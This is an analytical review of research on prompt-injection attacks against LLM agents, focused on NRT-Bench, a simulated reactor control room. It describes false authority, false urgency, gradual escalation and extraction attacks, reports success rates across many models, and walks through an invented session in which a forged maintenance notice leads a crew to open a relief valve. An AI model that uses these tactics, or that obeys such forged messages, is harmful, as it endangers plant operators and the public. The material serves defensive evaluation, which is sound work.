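Susceptibility to false authority varies greatly between models. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had language models attack other language models on 21 office-like tasks. In one task, the attacker could hide a forged update to reviewers' scores in an author's reply about a scientific paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell for this kind of attack in 47 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in one and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. In a separate experiment, the researchers added a paragraph instructing the models to prefer the original task description when later additions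 contradicted it. Successful attacks on this task fell from 13 in 45 to none. A plant could not adopt that rule unchanged, because a later message that contradicts an earlier one is often correct, for example when a gauge has just failed.

An attacker can invent a deadline or an emergency so that the agents skip their checks. This false urgency exploits their duty to act quickly when something is going wrong. Real emergencies sometimes justify departing from normal rules, so an agent that ignored every urgent message would also be dangerous. If a language model's instructions give emergencies priority, a convincing claim of one may be enough to make it skip checks, even though the model does not panic.

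Gradual escalation exploits the agents' duty to cooperate with colleagues and build on earlier agreements. The attacker starts with requests that any operator would grant and works towards the one they are really after. On the tank, the attacker might first ask about the level, then request a small change in the target, and finally request a large one. Each request looks reasonable compared with the one before, although the crew would have rejected the last one if it had come first.

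In an extraction attack, the attacker tries to make the agent reveal hidden information, such as which requests it may grant without approval, and then uses it. The attack exploits the duty of operators to answer questions about what they are doing and brief the next shift. Developers train language models to be helpful in the same way. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the forged review scores but was the worst of the three models at protecting secrets. It lost 38 of 60 contests, compared with 14 for GPT-5.4 and 12 for Gemini. In one contest, it refused to reveal a password, then printed it while explaining how to encode a connection string.

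A leak can help the attacker write a better forgery, though it does not itself move a valve. In the larger of NRT-Bench's two experiments, extraction on its own was the least successful attack family, and false authority was the most successful.

### Why several messages can succeed where one fails

Repeated attempts make an attacker more likely to succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The chance of at least one success rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, that probability would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for n attempts, which gives 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates are probably lower because the model resists some attacks almost every time.

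An attacker can also use failed attempts to improve later ones. In the contests run by Jain and colleagues, the attacking model had up to 15 rounds and could normally see how the defender had answered. On three of the tasks, it won 13 of 36 contests when it could see its earlier attempts and none of 36 when it could not, with the same number of tries. So most of the advantage on these tasks came from adapting the attack, which an attacker working through a fixed list cannot do.

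Earlier messages in a conversation can also change how the model reads later ones. Once it has granted several requests, they become part of the text it continues from, which makes it more likely to grant another similar request. Researchers demonstrated this in 2024 with Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless questions and gradually escalates. That year, Li and colleagues had people attack models over many turns. According to Lee, Choi and colleagues, people succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had let through fewer than 10% of single-message attacks. Both studies dealt with jailbreaks, where the user tries to get forbidden text out of a chatbot, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

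A longer conversation can help the defender too. In most of the contests, the defending model started each round with no memory of the previous ones. When Jain and colleagues let it remember them, the attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31%. It fell to 15% when they also rewrote the attacker's instructions to suit a continuing conversation. These figures come from only 54 contests each, but they suggest that a plant should let its agent see a sender's earlier requests.

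An attacker in NRT-Bench has up to ten turns per session. After each turn, it learns whether a defence blocked its message, whether the message disturbed a critical safety function, and how many alarms are active. It also sees a short excerpt of the crew's reaction. A real outsider would rarely get such good feedback. Even so, almost all the successful attacks in this simulator worked within the first three turns, so attackers gained little from continuing longer.

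### How well current models resist

Agents have become considerably more resistant to attack. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou) describes an earlier Gray Swan contest in which participants broke every agent and caused one violation for every 25 chats. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest that Gray Swan ran with AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each attack was a single message and normally had to leave no trace in the agent's final answer.

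Anthropic published test results for Claude Opus 5 in a July 2026 document called a system card. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures from the card showing that Opus 5 resists prompt injection much better than its predecessor and its competitors. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a web-browsing agent failed in all 129 test scenarios.

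Google DeepMind then tried a stronger attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 agents work together on each of 100 scenarios. The agents shared notes and had up to 320 attempts between them to make the target model use a tool unrelated to its task. The researchers switched off the defences outside the model, so the results measure only the model's own resistance.

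The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. The tests differ in difficulty, so only figures from the same source are comparable.

| Model attacked | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 20.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
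| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% within 15 | Jain and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% within 15 | Jain and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% within 15 | Jain and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | – | 97% within 150, 99% within 320 | Kurakin and colleagues |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 13% within 150, 34% within 320 | Kurakin and colleagues |

Gemini 4 Argon is far more resistant than the older Gemini 3.6 Flash, but its result depended on which model attacked it. When weaker Gemini models ran the attack, Argon resisted in every scenario for 150 attempts. The 13% came from using Argon to attack itself. A model that looks secure today may therefore become less secure when attackers get a better model, even if the defender hasn't changed.

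Failed attacks can also give false reassurance. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training models to resist injections, tested its own defence with an adaptive attack. The attack hardly ever earned any reward, but the paper does not count this as evidence of robustness. This caution makes sense because an attacking model that fails every time has nothing to learn from, as *Climbing the Hill* (2026) explains. When trained against a series of increasingly resistant targets, that paper's attacking model learned to break frontier models, including some it had not attacked in training.

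*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that the newer model resisted some attacks better than the older one but resisted others, including persuasion, less well. Disguising the text of a request succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in campaigns of 50,000 attempts, while adaptive attacks succeeded far more often.

Attackers with enough time have also got past models that resisted them at first. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, and only a check in ordinary software kept working. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that "no model is completely immune", and according to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

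### What does not carry over to a plant

Most of these tests involve chatbots, office assistants or coding tools. These systems are protected partly by the model's ability to recognize a harmful request, such as one to send a password to a stranger. In a plant, the harmful order may be an ordinary one. For example, lowering the tank's level by half a metre is routine on most days and dangerous only if the heater is near the surface. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions as the attacker's goals, to measure whether the model ignores stray instructions rather than whether it can spot harm. But those goals were unrelated to the model's task. An order about the tank, sent to the agent that runs the tank, would probably be harder to notice.

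Refusing is also safer for a chatbot than for an operator. Much of Fable 5's apparent advantage against adaptive attacks came from refusing to engage at all. If an agent refuses to act on a genuine warning that a cooling pump has failed, the reactor keeps heating up. A useful test for a plant must mix real warnings with false ones, and count both the real ones the agent fails to act on and the false ones it acts on.

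Some differences make a plant easier to defend. An agent supervising a tank needs only a few commands, and narrow settings can be much safer. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards on. Nobody has shown which of these two settings a control room resembles more. Operators would also probably notice hundreds of strange messages.

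But an attacker who knows which model the plant uses could practice on the same model elsewhere. Jain and colleagues replayed message sequences that had already succeeded. The sequences worked again 67% of the time against the same model and 12% of the time against a different one. An attacker who had practiced might therefore need only a few messages at the plant, but would have to guess the agent's instructions and the state of the equipment.

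The choice of model may matter more than any of this. Attackers succeeded least often against large models that run on their developers' servers, but a plant that keeps its data on site may have to use something else. Kurakin and colleagues also tested three leading models that anyone can download and run, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Within 150 attempts, the attacker succeeded in at least 95% of scenarios against each of them. China Energy and Nuclearn have their own models, and Claude Opus 5's results are no evidence about how those models would respond to a forged maintenance notice.

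## How was resistance to pressure measured in a simulated control room?

NRT-Bench, the test by Lee and colleagues, uses a simulated plant that the agents can damage without hurting anyone. The simulator calculates how the five agents' decisions affect the plant, so researchers can find out whether a forged maintenance notice can lead to an accident.

Three of the paper's five authors work at AIM Intelligence, a South Korean company, and two at KAERI. AIM Intelligence develops guardrails and attack tests for AI systems, so it benefits if plant owners take these attacks seriously (AIM Intelligence, 2026). The corresponding author, KAERI's Seung Geun Kim, also works on LLM agents for reactor operation, as in *Pre-Execution Dual-Gate Verification and Dynamic Procedure Reconfiguration for LLM Agent System* (Kim, Baek and colleagues, 2026).

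### A plant made of text

The simulated plant consists of 14 numbers, a set of alarms and eleven named systems, such as the turbine and the emergency diesel generator. The numbers include the reactor's power, the pressure of its coolant and the water level in the steam generators. At the start, the reactor is at full power, and the coolant is at 15.5 megapascals, about 150 times atmospheric pressure. The simulator advances in steps called ticks, and at each one, fixed rules update the numbers according to what the crew has done and whether an accident is under way. Each alarm depends on a single number. For example, the low-pressure alarm goes off below 15.1 megapascals.

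These rules are not a physical model of a reactor, and even the starting values are slightly inconsistent. Water at 15.5 megapascals boils at about 345 °C, so the simulated coolant, which leaves the core at 335 °C, should be about 10 degrees short of boiling, but the simulator starts that margin at 35 degrees. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern how the agents behave under attack, not reactor physics. The simplification matters little for testing whether the crew will give a dangerous order, but it matters more for measuring how often such an order ends in an accident, because that depends on the simulator's rules.

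The experiments use two starting situations. In one, the plant runs normally for up to 2,000 ticks. In the other, a small leak opens in the reactor's cooling system at tick 30. Pressure and level alarms follow, and by about tick 80 the leak has weakened one of the critical safety functions. The crew should switch to an emergency procedure and authorize safety injection, which pumps water into the cooling system.

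In a real pressurised water reactor, the protection system starts safety injection automatically when the pressure falls far enough. NRT-Bench has an alarm for the start of safety injection, but the paper does not say whether the simulator ever starts it without the crew. If the simulator never does, an attacker could cause a simulated accident just by delaying the crew, when a real plant would have started safety injection anyway.

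### What counts as harm

At every tick, the simulator recalculates six critical safety functions. Five match functions on the list that real crews use. The sixth, control of radioactivity, replaces the crews' separate check that there is enough coolant. NRT-Bench treats that check as part of keeping the coolant system intact.

Each function is intact, degraded or lost. The run ends as soon as any function is lost, and the attack counts as a success. The software records which message caused the loss. If a function is only degraded, the software logs this, but the attack counts as a failure.

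Many other tests of language models measure harm by asking a second model, the judge, whether the first model's reply is harmful. This works poorly for a plant because an agent's words and actions can differ. An agent might write that it would never open a valve without approval and then send the command to open it. A judge that reads only the reply would probably record a refusal. Another agent might agree to everything but never send a command, and the judge could record a successful attack although nothing happened to the plant. The judge is also a language model, so wording can mislead it, and a new version may give different scores.

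The simulator avoids these problems because it applies the same rules to the same plant data every time. AgentDojo, a 2024 prompt injection test, also checks the state of the agent's environment instead of using a judge. NRT-Bench extends this approach to physical harm. It uses a judge, DeepSeek-V4, to help find the turn in which an attack started to work, but not to decide whether the attack succeeded.

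Each attack has a specific goal, such as silencing an alarm or getting the crew to act without citing a procedure, but it counts as a success only if the plant also loses a function. The success rate therefore leaves out many rule violations that a plant owner or regulator would want to know about.

The measure also depends on the values at which the simulator classes a function as lost rather than degraded. The paper names the readings and systems that determine each function's status but doesn't give those values.

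A more serious gap is that Lee and colleagues publish no rate for crews that receive no attack messages, or only harmless ones, although they say they record unsafe actions without an attacker separately, as baseline behaviour. A crew could lose a function without an attack, especially during the leak, when the plant gets worse unless the crew acts. Without a baseline rate, readers can't tell how many of the losses during the leak would have happened anyway.

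### Who may do what

The five agents have separate jobs modelled on those of a human crew:

- the senior reactor operator is in command
- the reactor operator runs the reactor side of the plant
- the turbine operator runs the steam and turbine side
- the auxiliary field operator carries out minor jobs around the plant
- the safety advisor reviews the others' decisions independently

In each run, the same language model plays all five agents. The agents communicate only over an internal message system, where every message has a type, such as report, query, action or veto.

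Every action that would change the plant has an authority class. The classes run from L1, for the most routine actions, to L5, with an intermediate class, L2.5, and a class called DENY for actions that nobody may take. A fixed table, rather than the agents, determines the class from the type of action, whether the target is a safety system, and whether the plant is in normal, abnormal or emergency mode. Some of the entries from the table that Lee and colleagues published are below.

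| Action | Safety system: normal | Safety system: abnormal | Safety system: emergency | Other system: normal | Other system: abnormal | Other system: emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor or report | L1 | L1 | L1 | L1 | L1 | L1 |
| Minor adjustment | L2 | L3 | L4 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
| Major adjustment | L3 | L4 | L4 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
| Start emergency safety equipment | L4 | L4 | L4 | – | – | – |
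| Bypass a safety system | DENY | DENY | DENY | DENY | DENY | DENY |
| Override the safety advisor's veto | L5 | L5 | L5 | L5 | L5 | L5 |

If the reactor operator wants to make a major adjustment to the safety injection system, the action is L3 in normal mode and L4 once a leak has put the plant in abnormal or emergency mode. If the operator tries to bypass the system, the answer is DENY in every mode. A major adjustment to the condenser, which is not a safety system, starts at L2 and reaches L4 only in an emergency.

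An action's class in the table does not depend on what anyone says, so an attacker can't change it by claiming to be the plant manager or calling a major adjustment routine. The class does not show whether the action is sensible, either. During a leak, turning safety injection up and turning it down could both be classed as major adjustments, although the first would help save the plant and the second would endanger it. The table also cannot classify an action that the crew never takes, so it does not cover attacks that persuade the crew to wait before authorizing safety injection.

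Actions in the lower classes take effect immediately, while those in the higher classes first need approval from a console that stands in for a human supervisor. The paper does not state which class is the first to need approval, but several of the attackers' goals involve getting the crew to take an action of L3 or above, which suggests that approval starts at L3.

The console is a program with fixed rules, and Lee and colleagues say that it is not meant to model a full human operator. It never gets tired and gives the same answer to the same request, which makes the experiments easier to repeat. It is meant to show whether the agents ask for approval when they should, how they justify their requests, and whether they try to bypass the console. Some attacks aim to get a dangerous action past it. The paper does not list the console's rules for approving or refusing requests, so readers can't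 tell whether it is stricter or more lenient than a human supervisor would be.

The authority table and the console are active in every run, and ten further guardrails are optional. Lee and colleagues use "without guardrails" to mean without those ten, so even the crew in those runs has some protection.

### One session, turn by turn

An attack session lasts up to ten turns. The attacker is also a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, inside a program that AIM Intelligence has not published. At each turn, the program writes one new message based on the goal, the type of attack, the messages so far and a summary of what the last message did.

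The session below is invented but follows the published rules, assuming that approval starts at L3. The attacker poses as the maintenance department and wants the crew to open a relief valve on the reactor's cooling system. The valve counts as a safety system. The plant is running normally, the optional guardrails are off, and the safety advisor is present.

1. The attacker announces a test of the relief valve and asks for the current pressure. The reactor operator reports 15.5 megapascals, an L1 action that needs no approval. The summary tells the attacker that nothing blocked its message and that the reactor operator sent a report, and includes up to 80 characters of it. It adds that the plant is in normal mode, with no alarms and no safety function disturbed.
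2. The attacker asks the crew to open the valve slightly. This is a minor adjustment to a safety system in normal mode, so it is L2, and the command goes straight to the plant. Coolant escapes, the pressure drops below 15.1 megapascals, and the coolant system function becomes degraded. The attacker learns that the plant is now in abnormal mode, that one alarm is active, and that a safety function has been disturbed. It does not learn which function, or what the pressure is.
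3. The attacker claims that the valve has stuck and has to open fully before it can close again. This is false, but it explains the alarm. Opening the valve fully is a major adjustment, and in abnormal mode that makes it L4, so the reactor operator asks the console for approval. If the console approves, the pressure falls until the simulator counts the function as lost. The session ends with a success for the attacker.
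4. If the console refuses, or the senior reactor operator stops the test on the safety advisor's advice, the attacker has seven turns left. It may see the start of an objection and respond to it, for example by claiming that the plant manager has approved the test.

The third message would be logged as the cause of the loss, although the second had already done part of the damage. Researchers can trace this because the software saves every message, decision and change in the plant, with checksums for detecting later tampering.

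### Two experiments that answer different questions

In the first experiment, the attacker wrote new messages for each session. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 in eight configurations, combining three choices: no accident or a small leak, no optional guardrails or all ten, and a crew with or without a safety advisor. In each configuration, they ran 36 groups of attacks twice against each model, for 72 sessions per model. Two of each model's 576 sessions failed because of simulator errors, leaving 574.

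Each of the attacker's messages can respond to what the crew has just done, which is closer to how a real attacker would behave. But this makes comparisons between the models less certain, since one of them may have faced better attacks. The caption of the paper's main table describes the attacks on the two models as identical, but according to the text, the attacker generated them separately.

In the second experiment, Lee and colleagues sent the messages from 149 recorded sessions, in their original order, to four models. They added two models that anyone can download, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.5 35B.

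| | Fresh attacks | Fixed replay |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 | The same two, Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3.5 35B |
| Attack messages | Written during the session | Recorded earlier and sent unchanged |
| Sessions per model | 574 | 149 |
| Configurations covered | 8 | 7 |

Replaying recorded messages makes the comparison fairer, but the attacker can no longer adapt. For example, the third message might thank a new crew for opening the valve slightly when that crew has refused to touch it. A real attacker would change tactics after the refusal. The paper therefore describes the replay as a fixed benchmark, not as a measure of the worst an attacker could do to each model.

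The 149 recorded sessions probably all come from attacks on GPT-5.4-mini. They were drawn from a set of 574, which is the number of valid sessions for one model in the first experiment. In the configuration with no accident, all the guardrails and an advisor, every recorded session has a score that marks a clear failure for the attacker, and only GPT-5.4-mini resisted nearly every attack there. If so, the other three models faced messages that the attacker had adapted to GPT-5.4-mini's replies. Lee and colleagues warn that the recordings may be biased towards the weaknesses of the model they were written against.

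They then filtered the set down to 217 sessions and used 149 of those for the replay. (The main text calls these 149 the test set, but the appendix calls them the training set and lists a different test set of 43.) One filter removed sessions with middling scores, which apparently came from the judge model. The judge therefore seems to have affected which attacks the four models faced, although it did not determine whether those attacks succeeded.

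Another filter removed sessions with fewer than three attack messages. Because a session ends when the plant loses a function, this filter would have removed every attack that succeeded with its first or second message, and those may have been among the most effective.

Each model also faced each recorded session only once. Language models' responses vary from run to run, so a crew that survives an attack once might lose the plant the next time. Repeating each session several times would show how much of the difference between the models is due to chance.

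### What nobody has run yet

NRT-Bench supports more settings than Lee and colleagues tried. They report no results for the following:

- a station blackout, in which the plant loses its outside power supply and an emergency diesel generator fails, which threatens core cooling
- a broken tube in a steam generator, which lets radioactive coolant leak into the steam side of the plant
- a fully informed attacker, who sees every change in the plant, the agents' internal messages and the guardrails' reasons for blocking something
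- a safety advisor whose veto the senior reactor operator can override only with a documented reason, or cannot override at all
- attacks that consist of a single message
- crews in which different models play different roles

The two missing accidents are more severe than the small leak and threaten different safety functions. The results so far don't show whether a crew would be easier to mislead during a blackout, when more equipment is out of action, or would follow its emergency procedure more closely and pay less attention to messages.

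Lee and colleagues also leave unclear how much power the advisor had in the tested crews when all the guardrails were on. They say it could only report its concerns, but the full set of guardrails includes a separate channel for its vetoes, and their discussion of the results mentions an advisor that vetoed requests.

Other researchers could resolve many of these questions if they had the software. Lee and colleagues announce the release of the simulator, the attacks and the replay tools in their abstract, but they write in an appendix that the dataset "will be" opened. They plan to publish it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, but in late July 2026 the site's page for the paper linked to no dataset, model or demonstration. The paper appears to be a preliminary version, since a footnote refers to anonymous review and a final version to come.

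Even the planned dataset will leave out the agents' standing instructions. Those instructions could affect the results a great deal, as one added paragraph did in the tests by Jain and colleagues. Without them, nobody outside the project can check whether the instructions include the human crew's rule about messages from outside.

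## How often did the attacks succeed, and how far can the figures be trusted?

When the attacker wrote new messages for every session, the crew running on GPT-5.4-mini lost a critical safety function in 23.7% of sessions, and the crew running on Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37.5%. When Lee and colleagues replayed recorded messages, the rates fell to 11.4% for GPT-5.4-mini and 8.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The table gives both sets of results with 95% confidence intervals, which indicate how far chance alone could have moved each rate.

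| Model | Fresh attacks: losses | Rate (interval) | Fixed replay: losses | Rate (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 136 of 574 | 23.7% (20–27%) | 17 of 149 | 11.4% (7–18%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 215 of 574 | 37.5% (34–41%) | 13 of 149 | 8.7% (5–14%) |
| Gemma 4 26B | – | – | 18 of 149 | 12.1% (8–18%) |
| Qwen3.5 35B | – | – | 17 of 149 | 11.4% (7–18%) |

The paper's abstract gives only the lower set of success rates, 8.7 to 12.1%. Lee and colleagues cite them as evidence that "adaptive multi-turn attacks reliably push the operator team past a safety limit", but these rates come from the replay, in which the attacker cannot adapt. The attacker that did adapt succeeded two to four times as often. "Reliably" is also a strong word for the replayed attacks, which failed about nine times in ten.

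Gemma did slightly worse than Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same recorded attacks, but the paper's main table can give the opposite impression. It puts fresh results for two models beside replay results for the other two, so the bottom-row figures of 37.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 12.1% for Gemma are not directly comparable. A plant owner could wrongly conclude from them that Gemma is three times as safe.

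### Which attacks worked

The next table shows the share of sessions in which each type of attack led to a loss, with the number of replayed sessions in brackets.

| Attack | GPT, fresh | Claude, fresh | GPT, replay | Claude, replay | Gemma, replay | Qwen, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False authority (31) | 37.8% | 54.2% | 22.6% | 16.1% | 12.9% | 6.5% |
| Gradual escalation (41) | 29.2% | 50.3% | 4.9% | 12.2% | 7.3% | 12.2% |
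| False urgency (48) | 18.9% | 34.5% | 8.3% | 4.2% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Extraction (29) | 9.0% | 10.6% | 13.8% | 3.4% | 10.3% | 6.9% |

Other researchers have also found false authority unusually effective. In *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), GPT-4o-mini had to classify security logs as malicious or harmless. A plain order to ignore its instructions never worked, but a forged note from a security administrator made it classify 68% of the malicious logs as harmless. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested a small DeepSeek model that summarized emails. False authority succeeded 79% of the time, compared with about 40% for the other simple attacks.

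Under fresh attacks, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 differed most when the attacker relied on authority or tested the plant's rules. When the attacker posed as the plant manager to obtain an action of class L3 or above, GPT-5.4-mini lost a function in 24% of sessions and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 50%. When the attacker spoke through a compromised assistant, the rates were 28% and 48%. Claude Haiku 4.5 seems to have been more likely to do what an apparent superior or colleague asked.

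Another large difference, 17% against 42%, is harder to interpret. In these sessions the attacker tried to have a forbidden alarm silenced, such as the one for a reactor trip. The authority table returns DENY for every such attempt, so silencing the alarm cannot have caused the losses. The crew must have harmed the plant in some other way, or failed to take an action that would have saved it.

The replay results for individual goals rest on very few sessions. Gemma lost a function in 7 of the 18 sessions in which the attacker tried to mask pressuriser alarms, and GPT-5.4-mini lost one in a single session. Lee and colleagues had described resistance to this attack as universal because both models they tested stayed below 15%, but they had considered only fresh attacks. Gemma's result suggests that two models are too few to generalize from, although with 18 sessions its true rate could lie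 anywhere between about 20% and 61%.

### Why fresh attacks did so much better

The gap between fresh and replayed attacks can't plausibly be due to chance alone, because the intervals do not overlap for either model. A different mix of sessions doesn't explain it either. If the fresh attacks had covered the eight configurations in the same proportions as the replay, they would have succeeded about 27% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 37% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Matching the proportions of the four attack types instead gives 24% and 38%.

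Loss of adaptation is a more likely cause. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a prompt injection test that rewrites its attacks to suit the target, a filter called PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences with low failure rates against fixed attacks failed up to half the time against adaptive ones. That comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the researchers ran the adaptive attacks only on 40 cases already known to be vulnerable.

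The results by type of attack fit this explanation. Gradual escalation depends heavily on reading the crew's replies, and its success rate against GPT-5.4-mini fell from 29.2% to 4.9% in replay. False authority depends less on the replies, and its rate fell only from 37.8% to 22.6%. The two replay rates represent two and seven losses, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

Adaptation could also explain why the rate fell further for Claude Haiku 4.5, since the recordings probably come from attacks on GPT-5.4-mini. Some attacks do work on several models. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across 21 of their 41 scenarios and several model families, but they also collected 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model and on none of the closed commercial models.

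The filter that removed sessions with fewer than three attack messages probably lowered the replay rates too. In every remaining session, GPT-5.4-mini withstood at least the first two messages, so these openings may be weaker than average. The replay also stops when the recorded messages run out. If a recording ends at the third message because the original crew lost a safety function there, the next crew faces only those three messages, whereas a live attacker would have seven more turns.

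Each recording includes the result of the original attack, so Lee and colleagues could estimate how much of the drop comes from this selection. If about 17 of the 149 attacks succeeded the first time, selection alone could explain the whole drop for GPT-5.4-mini. If about 35 did, which would match the rate for fresh attacks, then replaying the attacks halved the number that succeeded. The paper does not report how many succeeded the first time. Until that number is known, the fresh results are the better guide to what a live attacker of this kind could do.

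### Four models that cannot be ranked

Lee and colleagues list a ranking of the models among the paper's contributions. In the replay, however, the best model had 13 losses and the worst 18, and the intervals for their loss rates, 5 to 14% and 8 to 18%, mostly overlap. Overlap alone would not prove that the models are equally safe, but a test that accounts for both facing the same sessions also finds no clear difference. If Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma were equally vulnerable, a gap of five or more losses would still appear by chance more than a third of the time. Researchers would need roughly 1,300 independent sessions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between loss rates of 8.7% and 12.1%.

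The replay reversed the order of GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but this means little because it rests on four losses. GPT-5.4-mini's 14-point advantage under fresh attacks also disappeared in the replay, and that does need explaining.

That advantage is probably real, at least against this attacker. One model may have faced better fresh attacks than the other, but over 574 sessions much of that luck should even out. However, the sessions are not independent, since those from the same group of attacks probably tend to succeed or fail together.

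This makes the published intervals too narrow, even though Lee and colleagues used a suitable method, the Wilson interval. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests, because the usual textbook interval shrinks towards zero width as a rate approaches 0 or 100%. When sessions are related, the intervals need a further correction. Still, the intervals for the two models would overlap only if they were nearly twice as wide.

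Lee and colleagues also ran each model with only one seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs, even with the randomness setting at zero. One agent solved 53% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 16% in all five. The best and worst models in the NRT-Bench replay differ by 3.4 points, which is within the 2.2 to 6.0 point range, and the replay had fewer than a third as many tasks.

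Newer models may be more consistent. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, includes five runs of GPT-6 Astra on 50 ordinary tasks. The model earned full marks in every run on 40 tasks, in no run on five, and in some runs on the other five. Neither set of agents was under attack, and a crew close to being persuaded may well be less consistent. Lee and colleagues say that their largest differences between single configurations, which concern the effects of the guardrails and the safety advisor, should be confirmed with repeated seeds.

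### Would the plant have been lost anyway?

The NRT-Bench results lack a comparison without an attack, which other researchers have included. In LongPIBench, the DeepSeek model did what the attacker wanted in 2% of email summaries that contained no attack, and the paper attributes such cases to the model's ordinary output. Watson and colleagues ran 150 trials without an injection alongside their 3,000 attacks on industrial documents.

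*SiLR* (2026) describes a closer parallel, a test of agents that change setpoints in a simulator. The researchers ran 60 attacks and 15 matching episodes without an attack. No attack succeeded, and none of the attack-free episodes ended in the same kinds of failure. Those 15 episodes provide a baseline, but they are so few that the true failure rate without attacks could be as high as 20%.

The missing baseline matters most during the coolant leak. With fresh attacks, GPT-5.4-mini lost a function in about 17% of sessions without an accident and 31% during the leak. The attacker may have exploited the confusion, or the crew may sometimes have mishandled the leak even without an attack. The leak made almost no difference for Claude Haiku 4.5, which lost a function in 37% of sessions without it and 38% with it.

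The extraction attacks, which aim only to obtain information, give a rough upper limit on how often the crews would lose a function without an attack. The crews lost a function in 9.0% of these sessions with GPT-5.4-mini and 10.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of the attackers may have used what they learned to cause harm, so the rate without an attack may be lower. It would not be much higher unless the hostile messages made the crews more careful. These figures are averages over both situations. If all the losses happened during the leak, the limit there would be about 18% for GPT-5.4-mini and 21% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

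The fresh results are well above these ceilings, so the attacks very probably caused many of the losses. The replay results, at 8.7 to 12.1%, are not well above them. They are about the same as the rate for extraction, and 94 of the 149 replayed sessions take place during the leak. Many of those crews might have lost a function after a polite question from the public.

Some evidence suggests that the leak itself did not cause most of the replay losses. Gemma lost a function in 12 of the 94 leak sessions and 6 of the 55 others, and Qwen in 9 and 8 respectively, so neither model did much worse during the leak. In the sessions without an accident, the simulator keeps the plant's readings within normal limits until somebody acts, so a loss requires a bad decision by the crew. But crews can make bad decisions without an attacker. The software attributes each loss to a message, but Lee and colleagues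 do not explain how it would identify a loss that no message had caused.

Running the same crews through the same leak with routine messages would answer the question, and would need no new attacks.

### How much pressure was needed?

Lee and colleagues introduce NRT-Bench as a test of pressure "sustained over many turns", but they report in an appendix that almost all losses occurred within the first three turns. They refer readers to the main results for the figures, but those results include no breakdown by turn. They also don't report the turn of the first loss, although they say they will.

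If the appendix is right, the experiments provide little evidence about long campaigns. An attacker who succeeds on the third message has seen the crew's reaction twice, which is enough to adjust a story but hardly enough to wear the crew down. An attacker who succeeds on the first message has not adapted at all. Without results for single-message attacks, we can't tell how much the extra messages helped.

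This also weakens the case that fresh attacks did better mainly because of adaptation. An attacker that needs fewer turns has fewer chances to adapt, and the three-message filter would have removed more of its successful attacks from the replay. A count of losses at the first, second and third message would show whether adaptation or the filter matters more.

Quick success would be bad for a plant owner because it would give operators less time to notice the attack. Operators watching the message log might notice an outsider arguing with the agents for ten turns, but would have much less time to notice two or three messages.

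### Small models and an unrepeated experiment

The abstract calls the four models "frontier" models, a term usually reserved for the most capable ones. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are their developers' smaller, cheaper models, and Gemma and Qwen are small enough for a company to run on its own computers. The results are therefore a poor guide to the strongest models of 2026, but they are still relevant to plants that cannot send data outside and have to use a model of this size.

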